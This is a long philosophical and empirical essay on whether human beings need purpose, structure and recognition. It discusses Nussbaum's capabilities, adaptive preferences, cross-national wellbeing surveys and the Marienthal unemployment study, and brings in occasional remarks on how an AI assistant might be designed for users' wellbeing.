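Theorists who include purpose on a list of goods have to explain why it belongs there. Perfectionists say that the goods on the list perfect human nature, so they face the same difficulties as naturalist arguments about how human beings characteristically live. Others say that the goods satisfy basic needs, but this can't help show that purpose is a need, because it assumes that it is one. Some theorists say only that each good makes lives better in its own way, and they rely on reflection to show this. As the encyclopedia points out, hedonists and desire theorists also rely on reflection in the end. But most of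 the people doing the reflecting are professional philosophers, who have spent their lives on long projects and may overrate such projects.

If purpose and recognition belong on the list, the recluse's life is worse than it could be, however content she is. It doesn't follow that she *needs* them, in the sense that lacking them seriously harms her. Her life may also be worse because she knows no astronomy, but few people would call that serious harm.

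Critics often call these theories elitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some defenders agree but say that an elitist theory can still be true. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which achievement or friendship benefits a person only if she enjoys or wants it. The recluse would then gain nothing from a project she found dreary, but a project she came to love could benefit her beyond the pleasure it gave her.

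None of this entitles other people to interfere. Someone can consistently believe that the recluse's life is impoverished and that everyone should leave her alone. An objective-list theorist can also put autonomy on the list, in which case pushing her into the choir would take away one good for the sake of another.

### Functionings and capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach partly because he distrusted both happiness and satisfied preferences as measures of how people are doing. In Robeyns's summary of his argument, we should not accept that a contented slave or an oppressed housewife is leading a good life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of basic justice on the approach. It starts with the question of what each person is able to do and to be.

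A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or voting. Functionings need not be strenuous. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) includes lying peacefully in the grass, so a recluse has many functionings.

A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. In Sen's example, a woman who fasts for religious reasons and a woman who has no food may be equally undernourished, so in this respect their functioning is the same. But only the first woman could choose to eat. Anyone who measured only their nutrition would miss this, the most important difference between them.

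A recluse can be in either position. Suppose another woman, in the next valley, lives exactly as the woman in the cottage does and is just as content. No bus runs to her valley, she reads poorly, and the nearest villagers would turn her away because of her religion. The woman in the cottage chose a quiet life from several open to her, while the other woman has no alternative. A hedonist who looks only at how they feel now would find no difference in their wellbeing.

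Owning things doesn't guarantee capabilities, because people differ in what they can do with what they have. A person in a wheelchair needs more resources than other people to get around equally well. Teaching girls to read usually costs more than teaching boys where custom discourages girls from studying. Nussbaum therefore distinguishes internal capabilities, which are abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that let her use them. Many countries educate citizens well enough to criticise the government and then punish them for doing so. Those citizens have the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one.

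Sen and Nussbaum hold that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who may have to go to school so that they have real choices as adults. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks governments should go further and promote healthy living itself, but Sen and Nussbaum reject this because they value choice.

Nussbaum makes one exception for adults, concerning recognition. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, then treats them respectfully if they pay it back and humiliates them if they keep it. The scheme is plainly unacceptable, even though every citizen can choose respect. Governments must treat people with respect whether or not they choose it. This exception covers respect but not esteem.

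### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Nussbaum argues that a decent society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in ten capabilities. Each nation may set the exact thresholds in keeping with its own history. None of the three supposed needs has its own entry on her list, but some entries are closely related to purpose and recognition.

| Central capability | What people should be able to do or have | Purpose, structure or recognition |
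|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length | None |
| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter | None |
| Bodily integrity | Move freely, be safe from assault and make choices about reproduction | None |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Use an educated mind and express themselves freely | None |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments | None directly |
| Practical reason | Form a view of what is good and plan their own lives | Purpose, as the ability to form aims; structure, so far as planning brings order |
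| Affiliation | Live with others and have the social bases of self-respect | Recognition, as respect for equal worth |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature | None |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | None |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms | Recognition, between fellow workers |

Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special role because she thinks they should shape how people enjoy all the other capabilities. People who are well fed but have no say in what they eat are being cared for like infants. This gives the abilities behind purpose and recognition more weight than most of the list, though she leaves each person to decide whether to pursue anything in particular. Play is also on the list. Nussbaum defends it by pointing to women who do a day's paid work and then all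 the housework, and she calls play part of what makes a life worthwhile. Designers of an AI assistant should therefore be slow to treat an evening of films as time that someone should have spent on something better.

The best support for a need for structure comes from an addition to the capability approach by the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who argue that people need to be able to count on keeping their capabilities. They worked with new immigrants in Britain and Israel and found that security about the future mattered greatly to their ability to use and enjoy every other capability. Nussbaum illustrates the point with Vasanti, an Indian woman who had left an abusive husband. While she lived on a loan from her brothers, they could demand the money back or turn her out of the house at any time. A loan from a women's organisation removed that danger as long as she worked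 regularly. This argument supports a need for predictable surroundings, which even a recluse has if her inheritance is safe, but not a need for routines such as fixed mealtimes.

Nussbaum also says that a nation cannot make up for a lack of one capability by supplying more of another. She is talking about what citizens can demand from their governments, not about whether meeting one need can make up for neglecting another. People whose government denies them religious freedom have a complaint even if they are comfortable and well fed. Researchers would have to study their lives to find out whether they also suffer harm that comfort cannot offset.

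Nussbaum chooses the capabilities on her list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She does not claim to derive them from human nature. We can learn from an account of human nature what people are capable of, but we then have to decide which capacities are valuable. Humans have an innate capacity for cruelty, but nobody thinks a child has been deprived if their upbringing suppresses it. Most children could probably learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle" while standing on their heads, but it does not matter if they never do. Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague idea, and says that people have to give it content by arguing about particular cases. For instance, many children with severe cognitive disabilities might be satisfied without any schooling, but she holds that their dignity requires schooling.

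### Whether to write a list at all

Sen has always declined to draw up his own list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) explains that people assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to defining human rights, and that the selection should depend on the purpose. A famine relief agency would look first at nutrition, while a city trying to reduce loneliness would give more weight to friendship. Sen thinks people have to select and weigh capabilities through public discussion in each context. He also thinks a "fixed and final" list would ignore what people will go on to learn about which capabilities matter.

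Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argued that Sen needed a list of central capabilities if he wanted a theory of justice. Sen often writes as if freedom in general were good, but freedoms conflict. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are bad in themselves, such as a man's freedom to rape his wife without penalty, and others are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. A theory of justice therefore has to specify which freedoms to protect. Sen had replied to this objection in a public discussion in 2001, comparing freedom to male strength, which is good in itself although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum found this absurd for freedoms that are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

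She also replied to the worry about democracy. Her list is open to revision, and she words it abstractly so that each nation's citizens, legislatures and courts can fill in the details. In her view, believing that a list is justified everywhere does not entitle anyone to force it on a country that disagrees. But she also holds that some things are too important to depend on what a society accepts, and that girls, for example, are entitled to an education even where the majority thinks otherwise.

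Nussbaum's argument about justice is stronger than Sen's. It is hard to see how public discussion could be fair unless people already had some freedoms, such as speech, that the discussion could not take away. Jansson (2016) similarly argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that Sen's procedure of reflective scrutiny cannot avoid assumptions about what is good for people. But Nussbaum's objection proves less about purpose and structure. A fair discussion needs participants who can speak freely and who respect each other, but it could still take place if some of them had no projects and irregular routines.

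### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster meant an adjustment that people make without noticing, and he distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

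Sen saw that satisfaction is an unreliable measure of wellbeing because people adjust to bad circumstances. Women who have adjusted to second-class status may report being satisfied, and a government that relies on their reports will see no reason to change anything. Nussbaum concludes that a theory of justice must include some entitlements that do not depend on what people currently prefer. Nussbaum (2014) adds that having capabilities encourages people to hope for more and so prevents such pessimistic preferences from forming.

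The recluse's contentment might be adaptive too. Perhaps she sent poems to magazines for ten years, had them all rejected and came to believe she had never cared about readers. Or perhaps she published several books and grew tired of the attention. She could describe her present life in the same words in either case.

But we can't tell whether to trust a preference just by knowing how it formed. Everyone's wants adjust to their circumstances, and often this is sensible. A runner with a damaged knee who comes to prefer swimming has not made a mistake. The idea that hardship distorts preferences is also easy to abuse. Outsiders who dislike a person's choices can always blame them on a hard life, and if she says she is happy, they can treat that as further evidence.

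In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader tried to keep the idea while guarding against this abuse. She considers a preference suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person could examine it in better conditions. Khader does not assume that people with such preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may want enough to eat, but have worked out that she would lose his support if she took more.

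Outsiders who suspect that a preference is adaptive therefore have to work with the person concerned to find out. The woman can explain what she gets from the arrangement and what she would want if things were different. She may need money of her own more than advice about self-respect. Someone could ask the recluse about her poems and show her a few magazines that might publish them. If she considers this seriously and still prefers the garden, there is little reason left to call her preference adaptive.

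Khader's approach is much better than judging people from a distance, but someone still has to say what basic flourishing includes. If it includes having a purpose, the recluse is suspected of not flourishing before anyone has talked to her. People may also change their minds in conversation because the other person is persistent or better educated. To tell persuasion from pressure, one would have to check whether they still held the new view after the other person had left.

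### Capabilities in AI ethics

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose that AI ethicists should study how AI tools affect Nussbaum's central capabilities. Like her, they deny that the approach derives its norms from human nature. They point out that people are also able to become hitmen, and that a tool that made this easier would not help anyone flourish. An ethicist who uses the approach therefore has to defend a judgement about which capabilities matter. Other researchers, including London and Heidari, use capabilities to state ethical concerns in a formal model.

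The proposal depends on what economists and philosophers call conversion factors, the conditions that let a person turn a resource into a real option. These may be personal (being able to read), social (customs about what girls may do) or environmental (climate). A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but is little use in a desert. Ratti and Graves want designers to ask which conversion factors users need to benefit from a tool, and how the tool's data and design account for them.

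They give the example of an algorithm that American health services used to predict which patients were at risk. Its designers treated past spending on healthcare as a sign of how ill a patient was. This worked for patients who could get care. But Black patients appeared healthier than equally sick white patients, because the designers had assumed everyone had the same access to care.

Ratti and Graves also describe an imaginary company that sends meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the recipients from medical records. The developers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, but homeless patients don't. They may also discard records that are hard to scan, and so leave out patients from poorer areas. To catch such mistakes, the developers would document how they built the tool, and software would flag passages in the documentation that bear on conversion factors.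 Ethicists or social scientists would then study those passages and discuss changes with the developers.

These are sensible questions, and more specific than telling designers to respect autonomy. But Ratti and Graves report no trial of the procedure, so it is unclear whether such audits would find problems that developers would otherwise miss. They deal with medical tools, whose intended benefit is fairly clear, and simplify further by considering only health. An assistant that talks to people about anything could affect all ten capabilities at once. It might strengthen some and weaken others, and Nussbaum's approach provides no way to weigh those gains against the losses.

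### What a designer would aim at

Suppose the recluse asks an assistant every morning what is on the radio. Hedonist designers would aim to improve her state of mind, so they would want the assistant to suggest the choir only if singing was likely to make her happier over the years. They would not object in principle to invented admirers, if these pleased her and the pleasure lasted.

An assistant designed on a desire theory would aim to satisfy her desires, so it would find her a good programme. On the informed version, it might also mention the choir in case she did not know about it, but it would not enrol her. If she wanted recognition, invented admirers would not satisfy that desire, because she would want it from real people.

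A designer who held an objective-list theory would want the user's life to contain certain goods, which might include worthwhile aims and the respect of others. Unlike the other designers, this one could think the assistant had failed a user who was happy, well informed and had everything she wanted. But the theory alone would not justify pressing her to change.

Designers following the capability approach would aim to make options available to people. They would ask whether the recluse could join the choir if she chose, which depends on whether she has heard of it, whether she can get there and whether the singers would welcome her. An assistant can tell her about the choir and perhaps help her get there, but it has little influence over the singers' attitude. It could also reduce her options while giving her everything she asked for. Nussbaum notes that people usually acquire abilities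 by using them and may lose them without opportunities to use them. If the assistant took over all her planning, she might in time become less able to plan for herself.

Success by this standard would be hard to measure, because records of what people do show only their functionings. If the recluse never goes to the choir, the records will look the same whether or not she could have gone.

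## Surveys of need and wellbeing across countries

Philosophers can explain what it would mean to need purpose, structure or recognition, but learning what happens to people who go without them requires evidence. Psychologists have looked for it mostly with questionnaires, and since about 2005 they have been able to compare answers to the same questions from more than a hundred countries.

### Maslow's hierarchy

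The American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed the best-known theory of human needs in 1943. He listed five sets of needs: physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which means becoming everything one is capable of being. He thought the earlier needs were more urgent, so a starving man thinks about food and begins to worry about safety once he is fairly well fed. He also thought a person could feel one need before completely meeting the one before it. The consulting psychologist Charles McDermid, not Maslow, first presented the needs as the famous pyramid, in a 1960 article.

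In Maslow's theory, self-actualisation is close to purpose, and esteem includes recognition in the form of respect from other people. Maslow treated a child's liking for an undisturbed routine, which is a kind of structure, as a sign of the need for safety. If he was right about the order of needs, a designer should attend to structure first, then recognition, then purpose, but only once the user's physical needs, such as hunger, are met.

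Maslow had little evidence for his hierarchy of needs. He studied self-actualisation in people he admired, such as Albert Einstein and Eleanor Roosevelt, whose lives could hardly show what everybody needs. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research and found little support for Maslow's ranking, or for any hierarchy. The hierarchy is also mainly a theory of what people will pursue next, not of what harms them. Someone may stop seeking respect, for example, because he has given up hope of getting it.

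### Respect in 123 countries

The psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener revisited Maslow's theory in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using answers that the polling company Gallup collected from 60,865 people in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. They measured six needs (food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy) but not purpose or structure.

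Tay and Diener compared these needs with three measures of wellbeing. People placed themselves on an imagined ladder with the best possible life at the top, and reported the good and bad feelings they remembered from the day before. In every region, people who had met more of their needs tended to report greater wellbeing. Food and shelter were most closely linked with people's place on the ladder, while social support and respect were most closely linked with good feelings. People who lacked respect also tended to report more bad feelings.

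Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", because meeting the needs it describes is associated with happiness worldwide. But he added that people can have good relationships and self-actualisation before they have fully met their needs for food and safety. This departs from Maslow more than Diener suggested, since the order of the needs was the most distinctive part of the theory. It would be a mistake for a designer to put off treating poor users with respect until they had enough to eat.

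These results are good evidence that recognition matters in every part of the world, but weaker evidence that it matters to every person. If nine villagers in ten feel worse after an insult and the tenth does not care, a survey of the village will still show that respect and good feelings go together. Mood may also affect the answers. Gallup asks people whether they were treated with respect all day yesterday, and someone who had a miserable day for another reason may well remember more slights.

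Tay and Diener also found that the link between each need and wellbeing was much the same whether or not people had met their other needs. They based their comparison of needs with vitamins on this finding, but it does not show that meeting one need cannot make up for lacking another. Suppose respect and friendship each add one point to a person's happiness, whatever else she has. Respect is then just as valuable to her whether or not she has friends. Yet a woman with friends and no respect is as happy as one with respect and no friends, so friendship has made up for the missing respect. To show that nothing can make up for it, researchers would have to find that people without respect do badly however much they have of everything else.

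### What self-determination theory counts as a need

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory sets stricter conditions for calling something a need. Before they accept something as a basic psychological need, they ask roughly five questions:

- Is it innate, rather than something people learn to want?
- Do people do better when they have it, and suffer when something blocks it?
- Is this true in every culture?
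- Is it true even of people who do not value or desire the thing?
- Does it make a difference that other needs do not explain?

The third and fourth questions correspond to two senses of "fixed": universal and independent of desire. So far, Deci and Ryan have accepted only autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic needs. They use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, not acting alone. A daughter who takes her parents' advice because she trusts them is autonomous, while a son whose parents force him to make his own decisions may not be.

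Whether purpose improves wellbeing is a separate question from whether people are harmed without it. In 2020 Frank Martela and Ryan considered whether beneficence, the sense of doing good to other people, should become a fourth need. They found that people who felt useful to others tended to have greater wellbeing. But people who felt they had a bad effect on others were not clearly worse off after allowing for the three existing needs. Martela and Ryan therefore suggested that beneficence improves people's lives without being a basic need. If they are right, helping a user to be useful to others may do her good, but she will not necessarily be harmed without it.

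### People who do not value a need

*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) tested whether meeting the three needs benefits even people who don't value them. Critics of the idea that these needs are universal think people learn their needs from their culture and benefit mainly from what they have learned to value. On that view, autonomy should do more for a Belgian student who values it than for a Chinese student who doesn't.

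In the first study, nearly 700 adolescents in Belgium and China reported how far their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were met and how important each need was to them. Those with more autonomy and competence had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression. Relatedness had no separate link to either. The results were similar in both countries and did not depend on how important people said the needs were.

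The second study covered 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. The researchers used data from half of them to develop a new questionnaire and from the other 526 to test their hypotheses. This time they measured frustration as well as satisfaction. The need for relatedness is unsatisfied in a student who has few friends and frustrated in one whose classmates shut her out. The table shows how strongly each need was associated with each outcome, after adjusting for the other needs and for health and money. A figure of 0.42 means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on the need scored 0.42 of a standard deviation higher on the outcome. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread.

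| Need | Satisfaction and life satisfaction | Satisfaction and vitality | Frustration and depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | No clear link | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues found that these links did not differ significantly between the four countries. They also asked the students how much they wanted changes such as feeling more accepted by the people they cared about. Having the three needs met seemed to benefit students who wanted such changes very little about as much as students who wanted them a lot.

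Neither study included many people who were clearly indifferent to these needs, so the results don't establish that the needs are independent of desire. In the first, the average importance of each need ranged from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, so the researchers were mostly comparing students who cared about a need with students who cared about it even more. In the second, students who had met their needs tended to want less change, so a student might not have wanted a change because she already had enough. The studies provide very little evidence about a recluse whom nobody admires and who is happy with that.

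Two experiments from 2006 came closer to testing such people. Mauricio Carvallo and Shira Gabriel studied people who say they have little use for close relationships. When these people learned that other participants had accepted them, their mood and self-esteem rose more than other people's. So people can enjoy acceptance that they claim not to want, but a brief improvement in mood does not show that they suffer serious harm without it.

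Other researchers have found that people's motives make some difference. They measure motives by asking people to make up stories about pictures, such as one of two boxers, and looking for themes of achievement or friendship. In several of these studies, people with a strong motive gained more from meeting the related need. According to Chen and colleagues, those with a weak motive also gained, but less. A designer might reasonably conclude that most users benefit from feeling competent, though some benefit much more than others.

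### Questions that change in translation

Comparing countries also depends on people understanding the questions in the same way. Chen and colleagues wrote their questions by moving back and forth between English, Dutch and Chinese, then had other translators translate the finished versions back into English to catch mistakes. Even so, some questions worked differently in different countries. In China, agreeing that "I feel free to do things my own way" did not fit well with the other answers about autonomy, perhaps because the Chinese phrase suggests independence rather than willingness.

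A Belgian result is more relevant to recognition. To measure relatedness, the researchers included a statement that the people important to the respondent understand and accept them as they are. In Belgium, responses to this statement were also associated with autonomy and competence, so the researchers dropped it along with three others. This made their comparison fairer but removed the statement closest to recognition. Recognition may be hard to separate from other needs, because people feel freer and more capable, as well as less alone, when those who matter to them accept them.

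The remaining questions passed a statistical test showing that each one measures its need about equally well in every country. Researchers can therefore compare how closely needs and wellbeing are linked in different countries, but they can't compare average levels, because people in one country may give consistently higher answers than equally satisfied people in another. Peruvian students, for example, scored highest on all three needs, but they may only have been more willing than the others to agree with positive statements.

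Chen and colleagues point out that few earlier studies of many countries made such checks, and that Tay and Diener's did not. This matters for a word like "respect", because people can give the same answer about very different experiences. An elderly man may report feeling disrespected because a boy failed to stand up for him, and a young office worker in another country may report the same because her manager interrupts her.

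Overlap between survey questions can also exaggerate the link between an unmet need and harm. One statement used to measure frustration of the need for competence is "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make". A depressed person is likely to agree with it whatever caused the depression. Some of the link between frustration and depression may therefore come from asking about similar feelings twice.

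### Wanting order and wanting status

People differ widely in how much order they like. In 1993 the psychologists Steven Neuberg and Jason Newsom examined the Personal Need for Structure scale, a questionnaire on which people rate how much they enjoy a regular way of life and how much uncertain situations upset them. People who scored high tended to organise information in simpler ways and to rely more on stereotypes. They also tended to complete the research sessions required for their psychology course on time.

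Despite its name, the scale measures how much people want structure and dislike going without it. A musician with a low score may still sleep badly because of her irregular hours without realising why, and a clerk with a high score may hate a disorganised month without being harmed by it. The scale therefore doesn't show that some people need structure and others don't. To find that out, researchers would have to change how much structure people have and see who is harmed.

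Questions about being upset by disorder come closer to measuring a need than questions about enjoying routine. Someone who can't function after an unexpected change of plan needs predictability, at least for now. But like the addict's need in Frankfurt's example, this need depends on something about the person that others lack. Giving everybody the same timetable would therefore be a poor idea, but an assistant could ask users whether they need predictability.

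The evidence on status is stronger. In 2015 Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the research and concluded that people have a fundamental desire for status, which they defined as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. People watch closely for signs of where they stand, choose groups in which they will rank higher and react strongly to threats to their status. Those with more status tend to have higher self-esteem and better mental and physical health. Anderson and his colleagues found this across cultures, ages and personalities, and argued that the wish to belong does not explain it.

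Anderson and colleagues reported in 2012 that business students they followed after graduation became happier or less happy as their standing among the people they knew rose or fell. This standing predicted happiness better than income did. The findings fit the idea that recognition has to come from people whose regard matters to the person. They also suggest that a man who loses a well-paid job might recover much of what he misses by joining a choir or a football club.

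But the review's definition of status combines respect and admiration, two things a designer needs to separate. If people suffer because others treat them with contempt, a club can solve the problem for all its members, but not if they suffer because they rank low. The finding that status is good for people does not show which of these causes the suffering.

### Purpose in rich and poor countries

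In 2014, Shigehiro Oishi and Diener compared 132 countries using Gallup data in which nearly 140,000 people said whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. Part of the reason was that poor countries are more religious.

People can have a strong sense of purpose without thinking that their lives are going especially well. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* compared 162 countries between 2009 and 2019. Danes placed themselves highest on the ladder of life, averaging 7.7 out of 10, while Indonesians averaged 5.3 and ranked 89th. Yet Indonesia scored 0.79 out of 1 for purpose, slightly above Denmark's 0.77 and the Netherlands' 0.74. Some richer countries scored higher still, with Iceland and Qatar both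 at 0.83.

This is strong evidence against Maslow's order, in which self-actualisation comes last. It is compatible with purpose being a universal need, since religion may be the satisfier that meets it in many poor countries, but also with purpose being a good thing that people can do without. Oishi and Diener found that countries where fewer people reported meaning tended to have more suicides, which is some evidence that lacking meaning is harmful. But rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, including how accurately officials record suicides, and the comparison does not show that the people who killed themselves were the ones who lacked meaning.

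*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. The survey measured flourishing with twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.10 out of 10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for people who never went.

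In the two questions on meaning, people rate how worthwhile they feel the things they do are and how far they agree with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". These ratings are part of the flourishing score, so a person without purpose scores lower by definition. Researchers therefore cannot use the total to show that people need purpose, though they can compare the answers about purpose with those about health. None of the twelve questions covers respect or routine.

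The statement about understanding one's purpose is also an awkward measure of whether someone has aims worth pursuing. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*, a companion paper, describes purpose as a sense of direction with goals anchored in a person's values, and uses this statement as an indicator of it. But a devout woman with no particular plans may agree with the statement because she is sure that God made her for a purpose, and a nurse who works hard for her patients may disagree because she thinks human life has none. If religious people take the statement to be about God's plan, some of the difference between countries reflects religious belief and tells us little about whether secular people are missing something they need.

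### Following the same people

A survey taken once cannot show whether a need lasts. VanderWeele and colleagues found that people aged 80 or over averaged 7.36 for flourishing, compared with 7.03 for adults under 50. This could be because people flourish more as they age, because the older generation was always more contented, or because unhappy people died younger.

Studies that follow people for years are better evidence. In 2016 Randy Cohen, Chirag Bavishi and Alan Rozanski combined ten of them, with 136,265 participants. People with a stronger sense of purpose were about 17% less likely to die during the studies, after adjustments for other differences. A bad mood on the day of the questionnaire cannot explain deaths years later, but an undiagnosed illness might, because it could leave a person too tired to care about her plans and later kill her.

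If the link is causal, it is the sort of evidence that Colton's account of risk calls for, and the many people who live to a great age without a purpose do not refute it. But going without a purpose is far less dangerous than going without insulin is for someone with type 1 diabetes. Someone who calls purpose a need on this evidence is using "need" to mean something that moderately improves the odds of survival, and would have to count regular exercise as a need as well.

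The Global Flourishing Study should eventually provide better evidence, because its researchers intend to question the same people every year for five years. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with mainland China added, the first round had 207,919 participants, 62% of whom answered again in the second. The proportion ranged from 90.5% in mainland China to 23.5% in Hong Kong. If people who have lost their sense of purpose are less likely to answer a long questionnaire, the researchers will miss many of the people they most need to hear from. They adjust for the kinds of people who drop out, but only using characteristics they have measured.

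The two rounds were about fourteen months apart on average. Padgett and colleagues warn that people's sense of meaning usually changes little in a year or two, so differences may take longer to appear. Studies of people who have just lost their jobs can show the effects of a sudden change more clearly.

In the second round, the researchers asked people how they were doing in various parts of flourishing and, unlike in earlier surveys, how much they valued each part. If these questions work as intended, researchers should be able to identify people who have little sense of purpose and do not mind, and see whether they are more ill or unhappy some years later than people who have a purpose and value it.

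## Studies of people who lose or leave work

When a factory closes, hundreds of people lose their jobs at once, whatever their health or temperament. They lose their wages, the structure of the working day, the company of colleagues and some of their standing in the town. Researchers can see what goes wrong afterwards, but then have to work out which of these losses caused it.

### Marienthal

Marienthal was a village of textile workers about twenty miles southeast of Vienna. Its factory closed in the summer of 1929, and more than two years later only one family in five had a member with regular work. A team led by Paul Lazarsfeld studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The team kept records on 478 families, took the life histories of 62 people and collected time sheets from 80 (history blog Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

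*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) describes people who had stopped doing things they now had time for. They borrowed fewer books from the workers' library and read the newspapers less carefully. Most of the village's clubs had declined. The few that grew, such as a cycling club that provided insurance, offered members a financial advantage.

People filled in time sheets showing how they had spent the day. One unemployed man wrote, "In the meantime, midday comes around". Late in the study, a team member noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The researchers hid, timed the walkers with a stopwatch and counted their stops. The psychologist Oscar Oeser later reported that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch, and that people were late even for meals.

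Timing how fast people walk is better evidence than a questionnaire in one respect, because it doesn't rely on a man's own account, which low mood can distort. The women had a household to run, which filled their day, so the researchers called them unpaid rather than unemployed. Duties at home apparently gave them the structure that the men had lost with their jobs. But walking briskly doesn't show that a woman is doing well, since she may be hurrying home to children she cannot feed.

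The village was also very poor. People no longer bothered to report missing dogs, presumably because they guessed that someone had eaten them. Lazarsfeld found that children took large lunches to school just after the relief payment and went hungry just before the next one. Jahoda and her colleagues sorted about a hundred families by attitude into unbroken, resigned, despairing and apathetic. The unbroken families had around 34 shillings a month per adult or equivalent, while the despairing and apathetic ones had between 19 and 25. Nearly all the families had lost work at the same factory, but those with less money were in a worse state.

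The interviewers wrote up their conversations from memory, because taking notes would have stopped people from talking. A more serious problem is that the villagers lost their work and their wages at the same time. Jahoda went back in late 1933 and came to support a work scheme run by an authoritarian government she detested, because she thought only work could counter the villagers' resignation. She may have been right, but the study could not show that, because nobody in Marienthal had received a decent income without a job.

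### What a job provides besides pay

Jahoda set out her theory of employment almost fifty years later. She borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Robert Merton, who separated the manifest functions of an institution, which people intend, from its latent functions, which they don't. The manifest function of a job is to provide an income. Jahoda thought it also had five latent functions:

- Time structure: a job imposes an order on the day and the week.
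- Social contact: it brings people into regular contact with others outside their family.
- Collective purpose: it lets them feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- Status: it earns them the regard of other people, and Jahoda thought almost any job earned more than unemployment.
- Activity: it sets goals that get people moving, which she thought most people needed.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* that Jahoda thought each function met a deep-seated need, which people also had in pre-modern societies. She also thought that in modern societies only employment meets all five needs regularly enough, and that hobbies and voluntary work can help but usually can't replace a job. Someone who accepts that people need purpose and status can still reject her claim about what meets those needs.

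Jahoda's explanation of why people need time structure fits badly with the idea that the need is universal. She argued that people go from kindergarten to school to work, and become so used to others arranging their time that they cannot do it themselves when the job ends. If that is right, the men of Marienthal were helpless because of how they had grown up, and a shepherd who had always planned his own days might have managed well. Structure imposed from outside would then be what Miller calls a societal need, which people have only in certain societies.

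The psychologist David Fryer thought Jahoda had portrayed unemployed people as too passive. In his agency restriction model, people make plans and try to carry them out, and unemployment harms them mainly because they lack the money to do so. Suppose a woman loses her job and stops seeing her friends. Jahoda would say that the job had brought her into contact with people, while Fryer would say that she can no longer pay for the bus or buy a round of drinks. A questionnaire would record the same loss of contact in either case. A generous benefit would repair most of the damage if Fryer is right, but if Jahoda is right, the woman would still need something to do among other people.

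### Which losses matter most

Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies, published between 1980 and 2019, to test Jahoda's theory. Some compared the latent functions of people with and without jobs, and others related the functions to mental health. The table shows three results for each function. The gap is how much better off employed people were than unemployed people, in standard deviations. The correlation is how closely the function is linked to mental health, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The adjusted link is the link that remains after allowing for the other five functions.

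| Function | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Correlation with mental health | Adjusted link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Unemployed people lacked status most of all, but purpose had a slightly closer link with mental health. We can roughly estimate how much each loss matters in unemployment by multiplying the size of the gap by its adjusted link with mental health. This gives about 0.14 for money, 0.12 for status, 0.09 for time structure and 0.07 for purpose, with very little for contact or activity. If the links are causal, money accounts for a little under a third of the total and the latent functions for the rest. Jahoda was therefore wrong to think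 that the modern welfare state had made financial hardship unimportant, but Fryer's account also leaves out a good deal.

The six functions together explained 19% of the variation in mental health. That is a respectable figure for this kind of research, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

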